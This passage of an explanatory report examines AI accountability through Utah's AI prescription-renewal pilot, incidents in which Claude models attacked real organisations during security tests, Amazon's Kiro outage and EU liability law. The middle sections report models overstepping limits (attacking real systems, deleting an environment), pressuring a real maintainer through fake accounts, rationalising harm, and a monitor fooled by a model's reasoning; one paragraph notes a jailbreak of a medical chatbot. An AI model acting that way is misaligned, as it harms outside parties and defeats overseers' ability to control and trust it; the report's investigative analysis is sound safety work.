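A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals and often disagreed with the first. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Counting only the other 3% as missed handovers raises the AI's share from 75% to 90%. But this method can only raise the AI's share, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals the first doctor approved.

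The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it failed to ask an important question. Automation bias could also have made them more likely to agree with the AI, as it did with the radiologists. The state has since begun an independent review.

### The critics and the state's replies

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

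The state refused. Its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), said that a doctor was reviewing every decision and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Each later phase would begin only once the earlier ones had shown the system was safe. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the letter gives no figure for how safe the system must be before the next phase begins. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not prove the AI is safe without them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

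Testers at the security firm Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into saying it would improperly increase a dose of OxyContin, an opioid. Matt Pavelle, who co-leads Doctronic, told MedCity News (2026) that this happened in a single session and that unsafe text from a chatbot does not authorise a prescription. His reply is convincing for opioids, because the pilot excludes them. For drugs the pilot covers, patients wouldn't need to manipulate the chatbot, because they could lie about side effects. They could also lie to a doctor, but a doctor might notice that they looked ill.

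The state's best argument, made in its memorandum, is that doctors often approve refill requests from a queue without much individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. The state concedes in the memorandum that software lacks the physical examination or face-to-face conversation that helps people decide when records are incomplete.

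Delay has risks too. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle calls these "preventable deaths" and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Because the estimate shows only an association, it doesn't establish how many deaths easier renewals would prevent, and the state says it has no robust evidence of benefits yet.

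### What pharmacists catch

People make many prescribing errors. In a 2009 study by Tim Dornan and colleagues, pharmacists found errors in 8.9% of 124,260 medication orders in 19 English hospitals. Just under 2% of those errors could have been lethal, but pharmacists corrected nearly all of them before they reached a patient. In 2012 Tony Avery and colleagues found prescribing or monitoring errors in 4.9% of 6,048 prescription items from English general practices. They rated one item in 550 as having a severe error. The most common prescribing errors were missing information, wrong doses and wrong timing.

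A system that copies an existing prescription should make few errors of those kinds. Its typical error would be to renew a drug that the patient should stop taking, or whose dose a doctor should change. If a person made this error, it would count as a mistake, because the renewal goes as planned but the plan is wrong.

Pharmacists are badly placed to catch a renewal that is no longer safe. A missing duration or a tenfold overdose is visible on the prescription, but a renewal of last month's pills looks normal. If the patient's kidneys have begun to fail, the evidence is in a blood test that the pharmacist may never see and Surescripts would not show. The AI and the pharmacist can therefore miss the same problem, so the pharmacist's check protects patients less well than it did against human errors.

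The pharmacist's check still has some value because pharmacists can see the patient, may remember them, and know from a label that the renewal came from an AI. Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's system cannot. These checks only help if the pharmacist has time to do them.

Giving the AI the patient's full medical record would address the blind spot more directly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring this but recommended only that Doctronic encourage it, or offer a free telehealth appointment instead. It judged that a strict rule would add little safety, because the list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most and many ordinary renewals go ahead without full records. It also valued the data the pilot would produce under the looser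 rule. Because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, it thought a strict rule might exclude the people the pilot could help most.

### How much evidence a low error rate needs

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases. If the true chance of a serious error is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

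(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in a million renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but the clean record alone can't show it. Avery's rate of severe errors is one in 550, or about 0.18%. Showing that the AI does better would take about 1,650 cases without a severe error, and the first two phases cover only 1,250 patients. Even a perfect record in both phases, at one renewal per patient, would not prove that the system is as safe as an English general practice. The comparison is rough, since general practices also start new drugs and treat more complicated patients.

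Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Both of the company's chief executives are co-authors. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and the study found no "clinical hallucinations", though with none in 500 visits the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions, because urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last visit. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) judged the evidence before deployment to be limited.

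The rule of three also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. A fault that affects only one of the 192 drugs could stay hidden through hundreds of cases handled correctly. The monthly samples in the third phase would be slow to reveal it. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and got one seriously wrong each month, reviewing 5% of them would catch such an error about once every 20 months.

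A model update weakens the old evidence further because the clean cases came from a different system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many handovers overcautious. But the extra approvals would come from cases that the old version handed over, so its record on approved renewals is weak evidence about them. Out of 1,000 requests, an update meant to approve the 87 that were handed over too cautiously might also approve some of the 193 that were handed over with good reason. Waymo's August 2025 software release similarly worsened its cars' behaviour around school buses.

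The company could easily rerun old cases through each new version, which would reveal some new faults. This would not fully replace new trials, because a new version might ask questions that the old patients were never asked. The agreement provides for regular updates and for using patients' outcomes in training, but it doesn't require Doctronic to restart the reviews after an update. TechTarget reports Mello's warning that once a health system has accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny.

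### Knowing when to hand over

Once doctors stop checking each renewal, safety will depend on the AI handing over the right cases. Declining to answer, or passing a case to someone else, is called abstention. Schneier and Sanders claimed that language models are as confident when wrong as when right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

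An AI system can use its confidence to decide which renewals to hand to a clinician only if it is less confident in the ones it gets wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A system that reports 97% confidence in every renewal and is right 97% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 3% to hand over.

The language models that researchers have tested on medical questions were only slightly less confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions, and the largest gap between a model's average confidence in its right and wrong answers was 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. In another 2025 study, Maxime Griot and colleagues removed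 the correct option from some questions, and models still gave confident answers.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), by Sravanthi Machcha and colleagues, found that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain on medical questions when uncertain. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little, but offering an explicit option to abstain helped considerably. Utah's system has such an option. These studies mostly tested models that are now out of date, and exam questions differ from conversations with patients, so the results can't be applied directly to Doctronic.

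Doctors' confidence can also be a poor guide to their accuracy. In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American doctors to diagnose written cases. They were right on 55% of the easier cases and only 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Doctronic's system, meanwhile, handed over 28% of its cases, so the claim that people know when they are ignorant and AI does not is too simple.

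The system also hands over a renewal whenever Surescripts shows a newer prescription, however confident the model is, and engineers can test that rule directly. No rule or confidence score will help if the patient has a new diagnosis that they don't mention and the records don't show.

How cautious the system should be depends on the costs of both errors. Suppose that a harmful renewal is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary handover. The system should then hand over whenever the chance of harm exceeds

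1 / 200 = 0.005

or 0.5%. By the rule of three, it would take 600 clean cases to check that renewals the model rates as just safe enough really are. Agreement rates from a small first phase cannot settle whether its confidence is that accurate.

### Answering for a missed handover

Suppose the pilot has reached its third phase, and a patient on apixaban tells the system that she has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the system should hand the case to a clinician. Instead, it renews the prescription and she has a haemorrhage. The pharmacist had no record of the ibuprofen because the patient bought it without a prescription.

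Doctronic would have to supply the explanation. The agreement requires it to log every decision point, so an investigator could confirm that the patient mentioned ibuprofen and that the system did not hand the case over. The log might not show why the model failed to act on the mention. Doctronic could also correct the error for every patient by adding a rule that this combination always goes to a doctor. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed such a rule for apixaban and similar drugs.

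The state has agreed not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber, relies on the AI and has no contact with the patient. This is fair to the doctor, who could otherwise become a moral crumple zone, but it removes the usual professional sanction because no individual licence is at stake. The state could still end the agreement, which would stop the whole service.

Compensation is less certain. The agreement preserves the patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that the courts have not yet decided whether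 an AI company takes on the same responsibility. A strict liability law would make the patient's case easier because the patient would not have to prove that the maker was at fault.

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, the first of its kind. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but contains no insurance clause. A policy makes it more likely that a claim can be paid, but the patient may still have to prove that the company was liable. The policy's limit also matters more than it would for a doctor, because one fault in the AI can harm many patients. Doctors' errors are scattered, so an insurer can predict roughly how many claims it will face each year. An AI fault that harmed one patient in 10,000 would produce 100 claims in a million renewals, perhaps all within a few weeks. If the policy had a total limit of $10 million, that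 would leave $100,000 for each patient, minus any legal costs that counted towards the limit.

Insurers disagree about whether to cover such risks. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, for example if its accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Later that year the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Cover like Armilla's depends on measuring the tool's initial performance, and this would have to be done again after every substantial update to the model.

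## AI agents that broke into real systems: human misconfiguration or model error?

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests, and Anthropic, which makes the models, had to read a large number of logs to investigate. People had set up the tests badly, and the models had continued despite many signs that their targets were real. Between July and September, Anthropic changed its mind about how much the models' behaviour had contributed to the break-ins.

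### Four tests that reached the internet

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to obtain secret data, the "flag", from a fictional company's network. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases from exercises that one outside partner built. The instructions told each model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, without the safeguards that stop public versions of Claude from helping with cyberattacks.

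| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How its reasoning described the target | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered one outside organisation's systems | Simulated, until it recognised a real company's name | It stopped the attack |
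| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied and altered a real company's user records | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget of tokens |

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, so the fourth case, from January, was not discovered until August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

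Leaving the connection open was only one of the human errors. None of the instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. The internal model lost its target because the test automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but another misconfiguration had disabled the command for ending the task. It tried to quit seven more times, whereas a person stuck like that would have phoned somebody.

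The models mostly erred in interpreting the evidence. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of a real system only about 1% of the time. The internal model did test whether the internet was real, but it also misread the results. It took 31% of them as signs of a real system, while a separate copy took 66% that way.

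Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's and the model could access its website. In Reason's terms this was a mistake, because the model competently carried out a plan based on a false assumption. Mythos 5's error is harder to classify. It was also a mistake if the model believed the internet was a simulation, but closer to a violation if the model realised it was real and carried on. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

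### How Anthropic divided the two

Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It considered them closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew this and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

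The company now calls the configuration error the proximate cause, and says the error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which the company calls biased reasoning, and pursued the task even when this could do harm, which it calls recklessness. It thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, but also that a model should behave properly when other safeguards fail.

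This follows the logic of layered defences, and it seems a fair division of responsibility. It is also less favourable to Anthropic's product than blaming the partner's configuration alone would have been. Still, the company was investigating itself. It has given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, access to its records and employees for a separate inquiry.

### Replaying the decision with one fact changed

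Anthropic's investigators had three main sources of evidence. The first was the log of actions, which shows what the model did and the responses it received. The second was the written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, that the model generates between actions. The third was replays, in which investigators cut the record off at any point, change something in it, and let the model continue. A second AI model makes up the responses from the outside world, so the replay doesn't affect real systems. By running the replay many times with and without the change, investigators can measure whether the change affects what the model does.

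| Model | What the investigators changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the test about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
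| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems were in scope, just before it acted | It stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was an established business | It accessed the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note forbidding access | It never accessed the site |
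| Internal research model | Offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty | It always quit within four turns of finding its target gone |

A turn here is one round of reasoning and action. The reminder's effect faded, which suggests that a model's own recent activity can outweigh an instruction. This matters in a run of nearly 2,000 actions. The results for Opus 4.7 support Anthropic's view that the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. They also suggest that the missing list of permitted systems was a more serious human error than it first seems.

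### The British replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. It had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a software project belonging to a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press that person to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

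The institute counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Nine of them came from Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Cyber Daily reports that the institute said it had mistakenly set up the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The institute also said it had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

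In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack from the point where the model was about to submit the code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The investigators edited this summary, adding up to 16 statements that said or implied that the project's maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

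Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, whether it was given all 16 statements or none. Yet when the investigators asked it directly, it needed only about four statements to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

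The facts alone stopped Mythos 5 in none of 25 cases, but adding an order not to attack stopped it in 22 of them. Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern in Anthropic's replays, ignoring evidence that the company was real but obeying a ban. A human air traffic controller who learned that a runway was occupied would keep vehicles off it without needing an order.

The British result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement made Mythos 5 abandon its original route. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, just before the model acted, while the British team put its statements in a summary at the start of replays that could run for 50 turns. Anthropic's statement also became much less effective within three turns. But the two teams studied different incidents, and neither tested this explanation on the other's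 case.

Other models had the problem to a lesser degree. In a further test of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5 in 1%. Of the newer Claude models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. But these models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues would not say how much of the improvement was genuine.

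### What a replay can and cannot show

Investigators can rerun a model from the moment of its error with one fact changed, and repeat the run often enough to estimate how likely the error was. The NTSB cannot do this with the LaGuardia controller's decision in the tower at 23:37. It can ask his colleagues what they would have done, but their answers may be biased because they know how the night ended. A replayed model has no memory of the outcome, so hindsight bias does not affect its decision.

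The internal research model shows why this is useful. Its log alone suggests a model that made an error, noticed and behaved well, because it stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would have stopped within 120 actions is

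1 − 0.945¹² = 0.49

or 49%. If instead the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is nearer the truth.

One limit of replays is that a model is right when it reasons that its surroundings are simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios that the responses it received were fabricated, and the British team left the model out of the main analysis of the incident for a similar reason. A replay that starts halfway through also includes everything the model has already done, and earlier harmful steps may make further ones more likely. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results and could not check all of them by hand.

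Replays also need access to the model, which its developer controls. Anthropic cooperated with the British institute, but a patient's family or a small hospital would probably have to rely on whatever replays the developer chose to run.

Even a perfect replay shows only which changes alter the model's behaviour. It can show that a fresh reminder would probably have stopped Mythos 5, but not what the model believed when it acted, or whether it can be said to have believed anything.

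### Whether to trust a model's own account

To find out what the model believed, Anthropic paused the record and inserted a question, but the answers varied with how it asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers when asked in the ordinary way, and in 27% when the investigators described the answer as a private note. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

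Opus 4.7 changed its answers in the opposite direction. In 75% of samples it said that it had authority to attack the company, but when investigators asked who had granted that authority, it admitted every time that it had none. The second question may have made the model think more carefully, or the model may have given in to a sceptical questioner. An admission obtained this way is weak evidence of what caused the original act.

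Models can also give poor reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models used when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to finish the task. If the errors had been random, some would have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

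A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer, even though the model produces it before acting, which might make it seem more reliable than answers to later questions. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

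Models do better when nobody plants a hint. Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, has made up at least one of its reasons. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of contradiction in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning did in 0.04%. The two studies measured different failures in models that are now old, so neither gives a rate for the models in these incidents.

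People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by giving a plausible reason why someone would choose that way, which an onlooker could have given just as well.

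So the LaGuardia controller's account of why he cleared the truck may be wrong even if he is honest. Investigators have less to check it against than they would with a model. They cannot rerun his decision, whereas Anthropic could compare what Mythos 5 said about whether its surroundings were simulated with how it behaved when the evidence changed. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools' output indicated that the surroundings were real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools can also invent things.

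Even so, Anthropic's investigators trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than their other methods because they have the most experience interpreting them. That is reasonable if they treat a model's account as a lead to check, but riskier when a safeguard accepts the account without checking it. Like the radiologists who saw the AI's answer first, one of Anthropic's monitoring programs repeated an error it was supposed to catch. When it reviewed the Mythos 5 record after the fact, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

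### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon responded differently to an incident with its own AI agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused an outage at the company's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours.

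Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. That service is not safety-critical, but the same kind of error could take down a system that a hospital relies on. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

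By default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected, according to Briefly, a news aggregator. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems.

Amazon had reasons to prefer this explanation. It sells Kiro to other companies, and its managers had set a target of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. An employee who takes the blame for a tool the employer is promoting could be in a moral crumple zone. But the explanation could still be true, so it needs to be tested.

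### What would have prevented the harm

Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, which supports Amazon's explanation. If the newspaper's account is right, the outage also would not have happened without the tool's choice to delete the environment, and that contradicts the words "not AI". The broad permissions can be one cause without ruling out the tool's choice as another.

Amazon's comparison with manual changes is a claim about how often a person would have done the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that one engineer in 1,000 with that job and those permissions would delete the environment, and that Kiro would do it once in 20 tries. The permissions would be a cause in both cases, but using Kiro would have made the outage 50 times as likely. Amazon could measure Kiro's actual rate by giving Kiro the same request many times on a copy of the system, but Amazon's statement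 includes no such test.

Without a replay, someone has to imagine what would have happened. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, applied a similar test to workplace incidents, asking whether each would still have happened if the AI system had the traits workers wanted. They concluded that 83% of the incidents came from a mismatch in those traits, and that developers' preferences could account for 74% of the mismatched tasks. But a language model made these judgements from news reports, which seldom contain enough detail to show whether an incident would still have happened.

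Anthropic's incidents also pass the test for both human misconfiguration and model error. Cutting off internet access would have prevented all four, whichever model was doing the exercise. Changing the model would have been a less reliable fix. When Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 always declined to continue, but at the equivalent point in the internal model's record, it continued nearly every time.

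For tests like these, the most reliable remedy is for people to block the agent's internet access. That does not help with an agent that needs the internet to do its job, as many do outside the laboratory. The British case is closer to that situation, because the institute had chosen to leave the connection open. Blocking it would still have prevented the attack, but the model did not get out through a configuration error. In such cases, prevention depends more on better instructions and a better-behaved model.

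Human decisions during training also shaped the model's behaviour. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. The company had doubts about the quality of the exercises, and its employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that one. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

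## The EU product liability directive and the UK Automated Vehicles Act: who the law makes answer

People who sue over an injury usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the other side took less care than a reasonable person would have. This test suits a controller or a doctor, because other controllers and doctors can tell a court what they would have done. It suits a trained model badly. Almost anyone can count coffee mugs, so a model that miscounts them looks careless by this test, but that doesn't show whether the people who built it were careless. A court can examine their conduct instead, but if they tested the model as thoroughly as anyone could, the injured person would lose the case and bear the cost of an error they had no part in.

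The European Union and Britain have each passed a law that avoids some of this difficulty. A new EU directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective software whether or not they were negligent. The British Act covers only self-driving vehicles and makes a company responsible for how they drive. Neither law settles whether anyone deserves blame when a machine errs, which philosophers have debated for more than 20 years.

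### Whether there is a responsibility gap

In 2004 Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. On his account, a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do and passes control to the user through the operating manual. If a candle burns a house down in ordinary use, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns while in use upsets this division because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child, though the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop and the parents did nothing but switch it on.

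The argument is weaker for most AI systems now in safety-critical work, because their weights stay fixed between releases. The developer chooses each version and can test it before release. The developer can also know that errors will occur without predicting a particular one. Matthias replied that a statistic is no guarantee, but that standard is too strict. People blame a driver who sets off half asleep and crashes, even though the driver couldn't predict the crash.

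Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, develops a fuller objection using the example of an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks. If the vehicle injures bystanders, the engineer is to blame, however unpredictable it was. A responsibility gap could therefore arise only when everyone had taken proper care. But people who take proper care usually escape blame for accidents with ordinary machines too, so it is unclear what difference the machine's autonomy makes. Königs doesn't rule out gaps but thinks they would do little damage, since careless people would still face blame and so have a reason to be careful.

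Others disagree with both of them. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that the technology creates any gap. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no sense. His objection seems to be partly about the word "gap". In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some gaps are welcome. For example, if a hospital has one ventilator and two dying patients, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a doctor the guilt of a decision with no right answer.

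Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* argues that too many people are responsible, not too few. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but he would wrong the parents if he shrugged it off as bad luck, so he owes them an account of what happened. Kiener thinks the same is true of anyone who causes a harm that their role obliged them to guard against. If the lorry drove itself, that could include its engineers, testers and interface designers. Kiener's account fits the invented methotrexate case well.

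Königs's distinction between blaming people, making them pay and punishing them is the most useful point in this debate for lawmakers. It can be fair to make a company pay for harm even if nobody there did anything wrong. A legislature can always pass a statute that requires someone to pay, but that doesn't make them blameworthy.

### One injury under the EU directive

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. Both make manufacturers strictly liable, meaning they must compensate people injured by a defective product even if they took every care. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9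 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

An invented case shows how the directive works. Ana, who lives in Lisbon and has diabetes, buys a newly released insulin pump in March 2027. A German company makes the pump, and a small Irish company supplies the AI software that sets the doses. The Irish company updates the software in January 2028. One night in February, the pump gives Ana several times her usual dose. She faints, falls down the stairs and breaks her hip.

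Ana can claim for her treatment, her lost wages and the phone she broke in the fall. Compensation for pain depends on Portuguese law. The directive compensates only people, so her employer cannot use it to claim for the work she missed. If the software was defective, she can demand the full amount from either company. If the software company were American, she could also sue its importer or its official representative in the EU.

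At first, her only evidence is the pump's record of the dose and the hospital's notes. These make her claim plausible, so the court can order the companies to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results and records of the update. It can protect their trade secrets and require them to present the evidence in a form she can understand. If a company refuses to hand it over, the court presumes that its product was defective.

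Ana normally has to prove the defect, her injuries and the link between them, but several presumptions help her. The court presumes a defect if the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A huge overdose may qualify too, but the companies could reply that the dose was reasonable given the readings from her glucose sensor. If technical complexity then makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect was likely, without explaining how the software works, and the court presumes the defect unless the companies can rebut it. The same applies to causation.

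If the evidence makes a defect 60% likely, a court that requires near certainty would reject the claim under the ordinary rule. It could accept the claim under this rule if "likely" means more likely than not.

Under the directive, a court may also treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. If Ana wins, other patients whose pumps ran the same version of the software might not have to prove the defect again, only that it caused their injuries.

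The companies cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, because they control the updates. They also cannot reduce what they owe Ana by blaming someone else, such as a nurse who entered her weight wrongly. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla owed only its one-third share of the compensation. Under the directive, which does not provide for punitive damages, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims all of the compensation and could then try to recover some of it from the driver. A company therefore gains less from having a human to share the blame. Ana's own carelessness, such as ignoring an alarm, could still reduce her compensation.

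The companies' best defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time. What they knew is irrelevant. They might argue that no one could test every combination of meals, exercise and sensor readings. That argument should usually fail, because a fault that is hard to find can still be discoverable, but courts have yet to apply the new rule to a trained model. Member states may also remove this defence for particular types of product.

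Ana has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the pump reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The companies cannot limit their liability by contract, so a cap like the $200 one in Doctronic's terms of service would not bind her. They can release a corrected version without automatically admitting that the old one was defective, so they have less reason to delay a fix.

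### What the directive leaves uncovered

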